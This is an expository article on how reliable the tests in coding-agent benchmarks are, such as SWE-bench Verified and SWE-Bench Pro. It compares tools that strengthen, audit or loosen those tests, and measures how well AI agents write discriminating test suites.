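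The agents wrote most of the added tests to kill these same mutants, so the rise to 96% shows that they could write the tests they were asked for, not how many new mistakes the suites would catch. A fairer measure would use mutants set aside before anyone wrote the tests.

LoLBench has a better basis than SWE-bench for deciding what the right answer is, because the expected results come from the proposal and the reference solution only has to agree with them. Peng and colleagues also reject any added test that uses the project's internal functions or directly uses a new name the proposal doesn't mention. The second rule would have excluded the pylint test that imports `get_annotation`, a name that appears only in the developer's fix. However, the method needs detailed requirements, and few SWE-bench issues are as detailed as a 5,000-word proposal.

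### UTBoost: agents' patches instead of mutants

UTBoost, which also corrected SWE-bench's log parser, tests real patches written by agents. GPT-4o reads the issue and the developers' tests, then chooses the file, the function or class, and finally the lines where a new test belongs. It then writes 61 versions of the added tests, most of them with settings that encourage variety. UTBoost runs the new tests on the gold patch and on every agent's patch that passed the original tests. When an agent's patch and the gold patch get different results, two researchers decide whether the original tests were too weak.

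One task from the plotting library seaborn required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The developers' test has values missing from both the x and y columns. UTBoost added a test with values missing only from x. An IBM agent's patch failed the added test because it removed missing values from each column separately and then raised an error when the columns had different lengths.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their new tests rejected 92 of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests for those 26 tasks. In SWE-bench Lite, they found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks, and their new tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed.

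UTBoost's wrong patches are realistic because agents wrote them. But UTBoost can find a weak test only if some agent has already made a mistake that the test misses, while a mutant can expose the weakness before any agent makes that mistake. UTBoost also can't work on a task that no agent has passed. When the researchers ran it, agents had passed 81.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

### Why the counts of weak tasks differ

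The share of tasks in SWE-bench Verified with weak tests is anywhere from 2% to 77%, depending on who counted.

| Count | Wrong programs tried | What makes a task weak | Weak tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, rerun for SWE-ABS | Patches by 30 agents, 2025 | A passing patch fails a new test | 10 (2%) |
| UTBoost's own count | Patches by agents, 2024 | A passing patch fails a new test, and reviewers agree | 26 (5%) |
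| PROBE, operators only | Single changes to the gold patch | A variant passes the original tests | 50 (10%) |
| PROBE, tests kept | All variants | A new test meets every acceptance rule | 211 (42%) |
| SWE-ABS | Patches by 30 agents, 2025 | A passing patch fails a new test | 251 (50%) |
| PROBE, all variants | All variants | A variant passes the original tests | 385 (77%) |

UTBoost's two counts differ because its tests were run on different patches. The tests exposed wrong patches in 26 tasks when UTBoost's developers ran them on patches from 2024 agents, but in only 10 when Yu, Cao and colleagues ran them on patches from the leading agents of 2025. The newer agents presumably no longer made the mistakes that the tests catch in the other tasks. A count based on agents' patches therefore depends on the agents as well as the tests.

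PROBE's 77% is the share of tasks in which a model tried to get a wrong patch past the tests and succeeded. A task counts even if no agent has ever submitted a similar patch.

The results also depend on the rules for accepting a new test. PROBE's total falls from 385 tasks to 211 if it counts only those with an acceptable new test. SWE-ABS doesn't require each added test to reject a particular mutant, so it can keep GPT-5's first tests, which accounted for most of SWE-ABS's effect.

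These rules and the choice of model probably explain why SWE-ABS lowers scores about twice as much as PROBE does for the same agents. SWE-ABS used GPT-5, while PROBE used the smaller GPT-5 mini. Li and colleagues also reran UTBoost with GPT-5 mini for comparison. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved under each set of tests.

| Agent | Original tests | With UTBoost | With PROBE | With SWE-ABS |
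|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 61.8 |
| Harness AI | 74.8 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 60.4 |

The lowest score isn't necessarily the most accurate, because a suite can lower scores by rejecting correct patches as well as wrong ones.

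The tools also reject mostly different patches. Across ten agents, PROBE rejected 329 patches and the UTBoost rerun rejected 129, but only 14 patches were rejected by both. Two random selections of those sizes from the agents' roughly 3,850 passing patches would share about 11. The most favourable explanation is that the tools find different faults, in which case neither comes close to finding them all. The new tests may also have rejected some correct patches.

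Differences like these are common in older work on program repair too. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which one combination of test generators exposed 274 of 381 patches that researchers had labelled wrong, while another tool exposed 143 of them. The set-ups differed in several ways, including how long they searched, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

Tests written to target each patch find even more failures. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) started with the patches Claude Opus 4.8 had written that passed SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 85.0%. For each patch, they had a language model try to write a test that the patch would fail but the gold patch would pass. These tests lowered the score to 58.2%. The 26.8-point drop is 134 tasks, nearly a third of the 425 patches that had passed.

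This count treats every such difference as a failure. Wang and colleagues compared agents' patches with gold patches in a similar way, and in two thirds of the cases they inspected, they couldn't decide whether the agent's patch was wrong. Writing tests for each patch also means repeating the search for every new agent, whereas a benchmark can reuse the tests from SWE-ABS or PROBE.

### The cost of a strengthened task

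Yu, Cao and colleagues compared what SWE-ABS and UTBoost cost in fees for language models.

| | UTBoost | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task tried | $1.60 | $2.50 |
| Cost for 500 tasks | $800 | $1,250 |
| Tasks strengthened | 10 | 251 |
| Cost per strengthened task | $80.00 | $4.98 |

The $80 figure uses the lower of two counts of the weak tasks UTBoost found. UTBoost reports the higher count, 26, which brings the cost down to about $31 per task, still six times as much as for SWE-ABS. The two tools also used models from different years, so the comparison reflects progress in models as well as in method.

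The table leaves out the cost of running the tests. UTBoost needed 300 hours of server time to run the gold patches and agents' patches on the tests. The table also leaves out people's time, which could easily cost more than a bill of $1,250. Two researchers reviewed the differences that UTBoost reported, and the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks by hand for tests that were too strict.

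## Checking that stronger tests still accept correct code

Researchers who add tests to a benchmark usually report how far the agents' scores fell, but a lower score doesn't show that the tests improved. Every solution still has to pass the old tests, so adding new ones, good or bad, can't raise the score of a fixed set of solutions.

Suppose a benchmark's makers add a test that compares the text of each patch with the gold patch. Many checks on new tests require only that the unfixed code fails and the gold patch passes, and this test would meet both conditions. But it would reject almost every patch written by an agent, including the correct ones. SWE-ABS would then count almost every task that any agent had passed as strengthened.

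The argument holds only if the patches stay the same and the tests give the same result on every run. Wu and colleagues point out that if a repair system runs again with access to the new tests, the tests may lead it to a better patch, rule out a valid one or use up search time it needed, so the number of correct repairs can rise or fall.

### A stricter suite that grades worse

To find out whether added tests help, a tester needs solutions already checked for correctness by other means, and has to count both the wrong solutions that pass and the correct ones that fail. In a hypothetical example, agents submit 1,000 patches, 700 correct and 300 wrong.

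| Suite | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Wrong verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 20 | 120 | 78% |
| With fair tests added | 40 | 30 | 70 | 71% |
| With over-strict tests added | 30 | 170 | 200 | 56% |

The true score is 70%. The fair tests bring the measured score close to that and remove 50 wrong verdicts. The over-strict tests catch slightly more wrong patches but also reject 150 correct ones that used to pass, so the suite makes more mistakes than the original did. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the over-strict suite was the most rigorous.

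Added tests reduce the number of wrong verdicts only if more than half of the patches they newly reject are incorrect. The fair tests meet this condition, with 60 incorrect patches among the 70 they newly reject, but the over-strict tests don't, because only 70 of their 220 newly rejected patches are incorrect.

Someone who plans to merge every patch that passes may care more about false acceptances. The original suite is the worst of the three by that measure, since 13% of the patches it accepts are wrong. But the over-strict suite, at 5.4%, is hardly better than the fair one, at 5.6%.

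### Over-strict tests and unstated requirements

Two kinds of test cause most of the false rejections that auditors have found in repository benchmarks. An over-strict test accepts only one of several valid ways to do what the task asks. A test of an unstated requirement checks for something the task description doesn't ask for. In February 2026, OpenAI called these narrow and wide tests, respectively.

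OpenAI's example of an over-strict test is the pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`, pylint-4551. The description never mentions that name.

The tests for the task sympy-18199 check requirements that its description doesn't state. The task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves xⁿ = a modulo p, meaning that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The function missed the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and one of its changes allowed p to be composite. The task description comes from only one of the three issues, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two issues.

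Such tests also favour models that have memorised the developers' fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. False rejections can therefore distort a ranking as well as lower all models' scores.

### Why 59.4% is not a rate for the whole benchmark

These examples come from OpenAI's audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. Over-strict tests affected 35.5% of the 138 tasks, unstated requirements affected 18.8%, and other problems affected 5.1%.

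OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct patches make a task hard to pass, so tasks with such tests are overrepresented in a sample of often-failed tasks. The percentages come to 82 flawed tasks, which would be 16.4% of the benchmark if the other 362 tasks, which the audit didn't examine, had no such flaws.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) shows how strong the selection effect can be. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description and tests of all 500 tasks and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both models judged that some reasonable fixes would fail in 117 tasks, or 23%. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agent submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved.

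### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. In the first, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%).

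These percentages, unlike the 59.4%, are shares of the whole public benchmark. They could still be too low, because neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. Outsiders can't easily check the verdicts. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published the finding but not the labels for individual tasks.

The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature. The agents' review found them in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers' in 9.4%. Both figures are far below SWE-ABS's result for Pro, where added tests rejected at least one passing patch in 97 of 150 sampled tasks. One likely reason is that a wrong patch that passes looks like a success, so reviewers have less reason to investigate it than a correct patch that fails. SWE-ABS also searched specifically for gaps and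 counted a task if the added tests rejected even one passing patch.

An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, which used analyses by Claude, reported lenient tests as a leading problem. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address. The audit also found an incorrect test for Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt has an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. The number 3 isn't in [5, 3.14159, 4], but the test expects "false" because the developers' code had the same fault at the time. The test therefore rejects a correct solution and accepts one that copies the mistake.

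*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive repair so far. Scale AI, which developed the benchmark, and Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Of those 480, 247 had faults in the grading set-up or environment, and some of these needed only small changes to the scripts that run the tests, so the total isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure of about 30%. In 141 tasks the tests checked requirements that weren't stated, and in 34 the tests were insufficient.

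### New tests that copy the gold patch

Over-strict tests are a particular risk when a language model can see the gold patch while writing new tests. After GPT-5 had loosened its own tests for SWE-ABS, Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected them by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks still had new tests that depended on details of the gold patch.

One of these is pytest-7205, in which the testing tool pytest crashed under a strict Python setting when it displayed a parameter made of raw bytes. The gold patch displays the value with an existing helper function and limits it to 42 characters. The helper's default limit is 240, and the issue doesn't specify a limit. A new test required at most 42 characters, so it could reject a patch that fixed the crash but kept the default.

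Yu, Cao and colleagues call 10.6% (53 of 500) a false-negative rate. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a problematic test, not the share of correct patches rejected. Suppose ten tasks have 20 correct patches each, and one task has an over-strict test. That test could reject anywhere from none to all 20 of the task's correct patches, so the overall share of correct patches rejected could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Finding the actual share would require knowing which of the agents' patches are correct.

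The researchers corrected the tests counted in the 10.6% before calculating their main results, so that figure isn't the finished suite's error rate either. The errors left in the finished suite are the ones their inspection missed, and they don't estimate how many there are. Their classification of 100 rejected patches doesn't provide that estimate, because they don't report how many of the patches were correct.

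### Trace each assertion to a stated requirement

The first safeguard needs no test runs. Aggarwal and Hu's instructions to their judges also work as a procedure for a person:

1. List everything the tests require of a patch, including names, values, types, messages and order.
2. Mark each requirement as stated in the description, settled by existing code or convention, or left open.
3. For each open requirement, try to describe a reasonable, correct fix that would break it.

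If such a fix exists, the test is too strict. Applied to pytest-7205, the procedure gives this result:

| What the tests require | Source of the requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying raw bytes doesn't crash pytest | The issue | Keep |
| The displayed value has at most 42 characters | The gold patch | Remove |
| The output for an object that can't be displayed normally includes "0x", the start of a memory address | The gold patch's formatting | Remove |

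In a less obvious case from *SWE-sweep* (2026), a test requires the program to shorten every version number to two parts, although a fix that turned "2.18.1" into (2, 18, 1) would be equally correct.

Language models can do much of this tracing. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges jointly flagged 89% of 112 tasks that human auditors had found over-strict. They also flagged 4% of 94 tasks that seemed fine based on both annotators' judgments and agents' results. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of those 94 tasks, so a second judge is worth having. But these were clear cases, and the judges' accuracy on borderline ones is unknown.

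The judges couldn't see the repository, whose conventions may settle details that the description leaves open. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code for this reason.

### Run several different correct solutions

The gold patch is a poor check on whether tests are too strict, because anyone who writes tests from it will make sure it passes. A second solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, is a better check. When Dan and colleagues changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution. They released the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

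Checking a test against one extra correct solution can expose a test that rejects most alternatives, but will often miss one that rejects only a few. If a test rejects 20% of correct solutions, the chance that five independent solutions all pass is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A tester would need 14 solutions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one rejection.

Agents can supply many solutions, but these are rarely independent. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged some tasks that were supposedly fine, and four of these had tests that require a particular choice, such as a fixed order for a list without duplicates. Nearly all the top agents had passed these tests, presumably because they tend to make the same choice as the developers. Wu and colleagues advise testers to look for solutions that behave differently, since several solutions with the same behaviour add little.

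A sample limited to patches that passed the original tests also can't reveal which correct patches those tests wrongly rejected. In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) kept failed patches too, storing 5,688 attempts by eight model configurations at 237 candidate tasks. They used the patches and logs to look for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches. After changing a test, they reran the stored patches to see which verdicts changed. They dropped 35 tasks, including some that they couldn't repair without changing the intended task.

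### Rewrite the reference solution without changing its behaviour

Testers who have few alternative solutions can produce more by rewriting the gold patch, as PROBE does. Nobody has to judge whether a rewrite is correct if it preserves the program's behaviour.

For example, renaming `get_annotation` throughout the program would expose the over-strict test in pylint-4551. But rewriting wouldn't expose the unstated requirements in sympy-18199, because every faithful rewrite still fixes all three issues and passes the tests. Rewriting can therefore supplement the first two checks but not replace them.

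### Keep an "uncertain" verdict

Some disputes remain after all three checks because the description doesn't fully specify what the program should do. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 differing patches and judged only 4 correct, but couldn't decide about 51. Tests that treated every difference as an error would reject all 77, which would make the grading worse overall if 35 or more of the 51 were acceptable.

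Aggarwal and Hu mark a task uncertain if their judges' scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, differ by at least two points. This happened for 57 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 71 in Pro. Wu and colleagues recommend publishing the number of undecided cases alongside the numbers of wrong patches caught and correct patches kept.

Benchmark makers can also report a score as a range. If an agent clearly solves 350 of 500 tasks and another 40 results are uncertain, its score is between 70% and 78%. They could also ask a project's maintainers to settle those 40, or remove the disputed assertions from the grading.

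### Loosen the test or state the requirement

A benchmark's makers can repair an unfair task by changing either its tests or its description. Dan and colleagues mostly changed the description. In a task from the security scanner vuls, two agents followed the instructions and reported a program's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The repaired description says that the ".app" ending should be removed. They removed a task if its test depended on how the developers had written their code, because stating that requirement would have given away the solution. Changing a description also changes the task, so agents have to attempt it again.

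A test's makers can loosen it and regrade existing patches, but the looser test may accept wrong ones. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the tasks that both judges had flagged. At least one test still had to fail on the unfixed code, the gold patch had to pass every test, and patches that had passed before had to keep passing. Aggarwal and Hu then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

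In the task pylint-4661, the issue was a request for pylint to store its data in a standard location under `~/.local/share`. The developers' test required a directory for cached files instead, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it. All 30 passed a loosened version of the test, but that version would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

To see how many patches pass only because a test is weaker, Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 failed patches for those tasks, 29% then passed, most of them in five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a related case that the removed check covered. Some of the 61% may be wrong for the same reason. A sensible further check is to run the loosened tests on mutants and other known wrong solutions that the old tests rejected.

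The two kinds of correction can move a score far in opposite directions. For Trae running Doubao-Seed-Code, SWE-ABS's added tests lower the score from 78.8% to 62.2%, while counting every patch that passes Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests raises it to 87.8%. If both sets of changes were right and the 45 patches gained by loosening also passed the added tests, the score would be 71.2%.

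## Having AI agents write the tests

Language models wrote most of the added tests described so far, but they usually had access to a reference solution. New software doesn't have one, so an agent has to work out from a written description what to test and what the correct results are. If agents could do this reliably, the same kind of system could write both the code and the tests that grade it.

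Writing a good test suite takes at least three abilities. HumanEval's task 58, the sorted common elements of two lists, shows how they differ:

- A valid test passes on correct code. `common([1], [1]) == [1]` is valid, but almost any attempt at the task passes it too.
- A test reproduces a known bug if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the fixed one. The input [6, 8, 1] for both lists does this for ChatGPT's unsorted answer.
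- A suite discriminates if it accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, including mistakes its author has never seen. The [6, 8, 1] test isn't enough for this, because it accepts a program that keeps repeated elements.

Grading depends on discrimination. Researchers measured reproduction first, since that takes only one faulty program and one fix.

### Reproducing a known bug

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adapts SWE-bench's tasks by giving the agent the issue and the old code and asking it to write tests instead of a fix. The agent succeeds if at least one test reproduces the bug and none fails after the gold patch. The best set-up, SWE-agent running GPT-4 with an instruction to run its own tests, succeeded on 18.5% of 276 issues.

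Mündler and colleagues also had SWE-agent write both a fix and tests for each issue, and kept only the fixes that passed SWE-agent's tests. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct, more than twice the share without the filter. But the filter kept only 20% of the correct fixes. SWE-agent had solved about 50 issues, so the filter kept roughly 10 correct fixes and 11 wrong ones, and discarded roughly 40 correct ones.

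*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds wrong solutions, called mutants, for the tests to catch. The researchers made 2,636 mutants for 800 tasks, of which 500 are in Python and 300 are in nine other languages. To make each one, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 edits the files that the gold patch changed, using one of five strategies based on mistakes that models often make. Each mutant has to run and fail at least one official fail-to-pass test. A model then writes ten test suites per task, and the researchers keep the mutants that pass the most suites.

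The table shows how four models from 2025 did on the Python tasks when they wrote a suite from scratch with a simple agent.

| Model | Suite runs | Suite reproduces the bug | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 29.8% | 63.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 79.4% | 14.6% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% | 10.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 59.8% | 8.0% | 25.6% |

With the more capable Claude Code agent, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 40.4% of the bugs and killed 71.7% of the mutants.

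DeepSeek-V3.1 killed 36% of the mutants but reproduced only 10% of the bugs. A likely reason for the gap is that the paper's definition of a killed mutant doesn't require the suite to pass on the correct code, so a suite that fails on every program would kill every mutant.

Tests written by the seven models in the study killed an average of 71.0% of the mutants made by fixed rules, but only 39.8% of those made by the agent. Some of that gap exists because Sun and colleagues selected the agent's mutants for evading tests written by a model.

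### TestSuiteBench: breaking one requirement at a time

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) has agents write the whole test suite for an application from its specification alone, without seeing the application or using the internet. It includes 165 open-source command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The median specification has about 5,600 words, and the median reference suite has 679 tests.

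Each application has an average of 74 mutants, and each mutant should break just one requirement. The researchers build them like this:

1. A coding agent writes a specification that describes every behaviour the reference tests check.
2. For each section of the specification, an algorithm picks six reference tests as targets, so that the mutants cover the whole document evenly.
3. For each target, an agent changes the reference program so that it violates a requirement in that section and fails the target test.
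4. The researchers keep the best three mutants per section, preferring those that fail few other tests. An agent then refines these so that they fail even fewer.
5. They discard any mutant that passes its target test or fails more than 20% of the others.

73% of the mutants fail exactly one reference test. The specification for one application, the code-search tool ast-grep, allows the `run` command to take several files, and one mutant ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files, which killed the mutant. GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one file at a time, so the mutant survived.

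A mutant that fails only one test may be unrealistically narrow. For hostctl, a tool that manages a computer's list of host names, an agent first wrote a mutant that failed only if the user added three domains with the same names as in the target test. Nobody could expect a test writer to guess those names. Egashira's team therefore instructed the agent to change the program's logic, and the new mutant keeps only the first of three domains, whatever their names.

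The next table gives the main results. The mutation score counts only valid tests, meaning those that pass on the reference program. Each agent also wrote its own version of the application from the same specification, and the fourth column shows how many reference tests that version passed.

| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own program | Cost of the tests per application |
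|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

Opus 5 evidently understood most of what the specifications required, since nearly all its tests were valid and its programs passed most of the reference tests. Yet its tests missed almost half of the mutants. Someone who saw only a large suite of valid, passing tests could not tell that the suite missed so many.

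A program that passes 91.8% of 679 reference tests would fail about 56 of them, so it still has plenty of faults to find. Egashira and colleagues ran each agent's tests on the reference program and its mutants, and ran each agent's program on the reference tests. These scores therefore don't show how many of the faults in an agent's program its own tests would catch.

### Why the reference program didn't help

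The mutation scores may have been low because the agents were unsure of the right results and avoided difficult cases. To check this, Egashira's team let GPT-5.6 Sol run the reference program while it wrote its tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

The reference program is an oracle, so it gives the right result for any input, but the agent has to choose the inputs. In the ast-grep example, Sol could have run the program to see the right output for two files, but only if it had thought of using two files.

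Sol also wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. The reference program might be more useful to an agent that tests more thoroughly, but the researchers tried it only with Sol.

Suite size doesn't explain everything, because Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. Some of its tests used the right input but checked the output poorly. For example, one mutant produced a command-completion script for the Zsh shell when the user asked for an Elvish shell script. Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant survived.

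Sol's mutation score rose from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% at a very high one, while the cost per application rose from $0.45 to $2.40. Combining models helped less than raising the reasoning effort. Opus 5 alone killed 54% of the 12,130 mutants, and adding the suites by Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%. If the three models had missed mutants independently, the combined suites would have killed about 82%. Some mutants are harder to catch than others, but the overlap in misses still means that a second or third model doesn't provide a fully independent check.

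Real projects would probably be harder still. When Egashira's team replaced their own specifications with the developers' documentation for 30 applications, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. It's also uncertain how closely the mutants resemble real faults.

### SWEPatchTest: judging real patches

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agent-written tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, using patches that agents also wrote. The researchers collected 82,579 patches for 619 repository tasks in ten programming languages. For each task, an agent writes tests for the issue, and the researchers run them on the unfixed code, the gold patch and all the agents' patches.

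| Model | Issues reproduced | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Joint criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

To meet the joint criterion, a suite has to reproduce the issue, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. An average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 incorrect ones, so the suite has to classify about 134 patches without a mistake. If it had a 98% chance of classifying each patch correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would meet the criterion only about 7% of the time.

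The 9.21% is therefore a poor guide to how often a verdict is wrong, and the average rates are more useful. Sol's tests accepted only half of the correct patches but rejected most of the incorrect ones, so on an equal mix of the two, at least 80% of the patches that passed would be correct. Opus 5 looks like a better choice for most purposes because it rejected nearly as many incorrect patches and accepted far more correct ones. Its lower score on the joint criterion could be due to chance.

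The labels "correct" and "incorrect" come from the official tests, which are sometimes wrong. A generated test that catches a real fault loses credit if the official tests missed that fault. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model rate the official tests, removing tasks with low ratings, and reviewing the results by hand.

Some labels remain doubtful. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start if a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but Sol's test doesn't, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. Sol's test also requires an error if the list is empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue doesn't mention either behaviour.

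The tasks are also harder than average, because the researchers removed those whose issues a panel of test-writing agents could consistently reproduce.

### When the code and the tests share a misunderstanding

Suppose a model misreads task 58 and thinks that repeated elements should stay in the result. It might then write a program that keeps them, along with this test:

```python
assert common([2, 2], [2]) == [2, 2]
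```

Wu and colleagues warn that a generated test can cover new behaviour and still rest on the same misreading of the issue that produced a broken patch. The broken patch then passes, and a correct solution would fail. Hiding the tests from the coding agent doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't add a second reading of the task.

An invented example shows how much a second reading of the task could help. A model misreads 20 of 100 tasks but otherwise writes perfect code and tests. If it writes both from the same reading, all 100 programs pass, including the 20 that are wrong, so the test results don't help separate correct programs from wrong ones.

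Now suppose another model writes the tests and also misreads 20 tasks, independently of the coder. Both read 64 tasks correctly and both misread about four. At most 68 programs then pass, and at least 94% of those are correct. But at least 32 programs fail, and 16 of these are correct programs that failed because the test was wrong. Somebody has to review the failures to find out whether the program or the test is wrong.

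Two real models would do worse than this, because an ambiguous sentence in the task can mislead both of them in the same way. None of the benchmarks above measures how often this happens. Sun and colleagues found that misunderstanding the issue was among the most common reasons for failure in nine programming languages, but didn't give a count.

A mutation score can't reveal a misunderstanding shared by the program and its tests, because it is calculated on the assumption that the original program is correct. If that program wrongly keeps repeated elements, a mutant that removes them is a correct solution, but a test with the same mistake kills it. Tests that fit the wrong program more closely therefore get a higher score.

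### Feeding surviving mutants back to the test writer

When the starting program is correct, surviving mutants can help an agent choose test inputs, which agents do badly. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MutGen, a tool that shows a model the mutants its tests haven't killed and asks for more tests.

One of their examples is a Java version of HumanEval's date checker. A mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1` for months with 30 days, so it rejects the first of April. The model had tended to test day 0 and days well inside the month, which don't expose the change. With mutant feedback, its tests killed every mutant of the program after two rounds, while with an ordinary prompt the mutation score stayed at 53% even after four.

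The table shows average mutation scores for 204 short Java programs. MutGen and the plain prompt both used the open model Llama 3.3 70B, while EvoSuite is an older tool that searches for tests with high coverage.

| Source of the tests | HumanEval programs | LeetCode programs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 69.5% | 58.9% |
| Plain prompt | 77.9% | 69.9% |
| MutGen | 89.5% | 89.1% |

All three had line coverage above 95%, so coverage would hardly have distinguished them. For one program, the model's tests reached 100% coverage but killed only 4% of the mutants.

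MutGen's advantage overstates how much the mutant feedback helps. MutGen also summarises the code and repairs failing tests, and the summaries contributed more than the mutant feedback did. In addition, the scores count the same mutants that the model had seen, so they don't show how well the tests would catch new faults.

MutGen also assumes that the program is correct. When a test fails because the program returns a different value than expected, MutGen prompts the model to replace the expected value with the program's output, and to change a failing `assertTrue` to `assertFalse`. HumanEval's original date checker wrongly rejected 12-31-1999. This rule would change a correct test for that date into one that requires the program to reject it.

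Meta uses mutants in a similar way on its own products. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe its tool, ACH:

1. Engineers supply a description of a concern, such as past privacy bugs.
2. A language model writes a similar fault into a class, which is a unit of code.
3. ACH keeps the mutant only if it builds and passes all the existing tests, which means that those tests have a gap.
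4. A model checks whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
5. A model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 classes. It produced 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests, judged 4,660 of them non-equivalent, and wrote 571 new tests. These killed an estimated 15% of the non-equivalent mutants, while tests from an earlier Meta tool that aims for coverage killed 2.4%. Almost half of the new tests (277) didn't raise line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded them. Messenger and WhatsApp engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%.

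Every test from ACH must pass on the current code, so it can catch future faults but not present ones. A follow-up from Meta, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), calls this limit the "Regression Only Trap". It proposes "catching" tests, which are meant to fail on a new change if the change contains a bug. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes the company's first system for generating such tests. Catching tests bring back the need for an oracle, since a failure may come from a bug in the change or from a mistake in the test.

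Tests for grading AI-written code also have to fail on wrong programs that haven't been written yet, so their expected results have to come from the task and not from the program they test.

Better selection of training data may also help. Lu and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of test writing, chosen for how well the resulting tests distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. The model met their joint criterion on 3.9% of tasks, up from 1.3%, and its average success rate at fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%.

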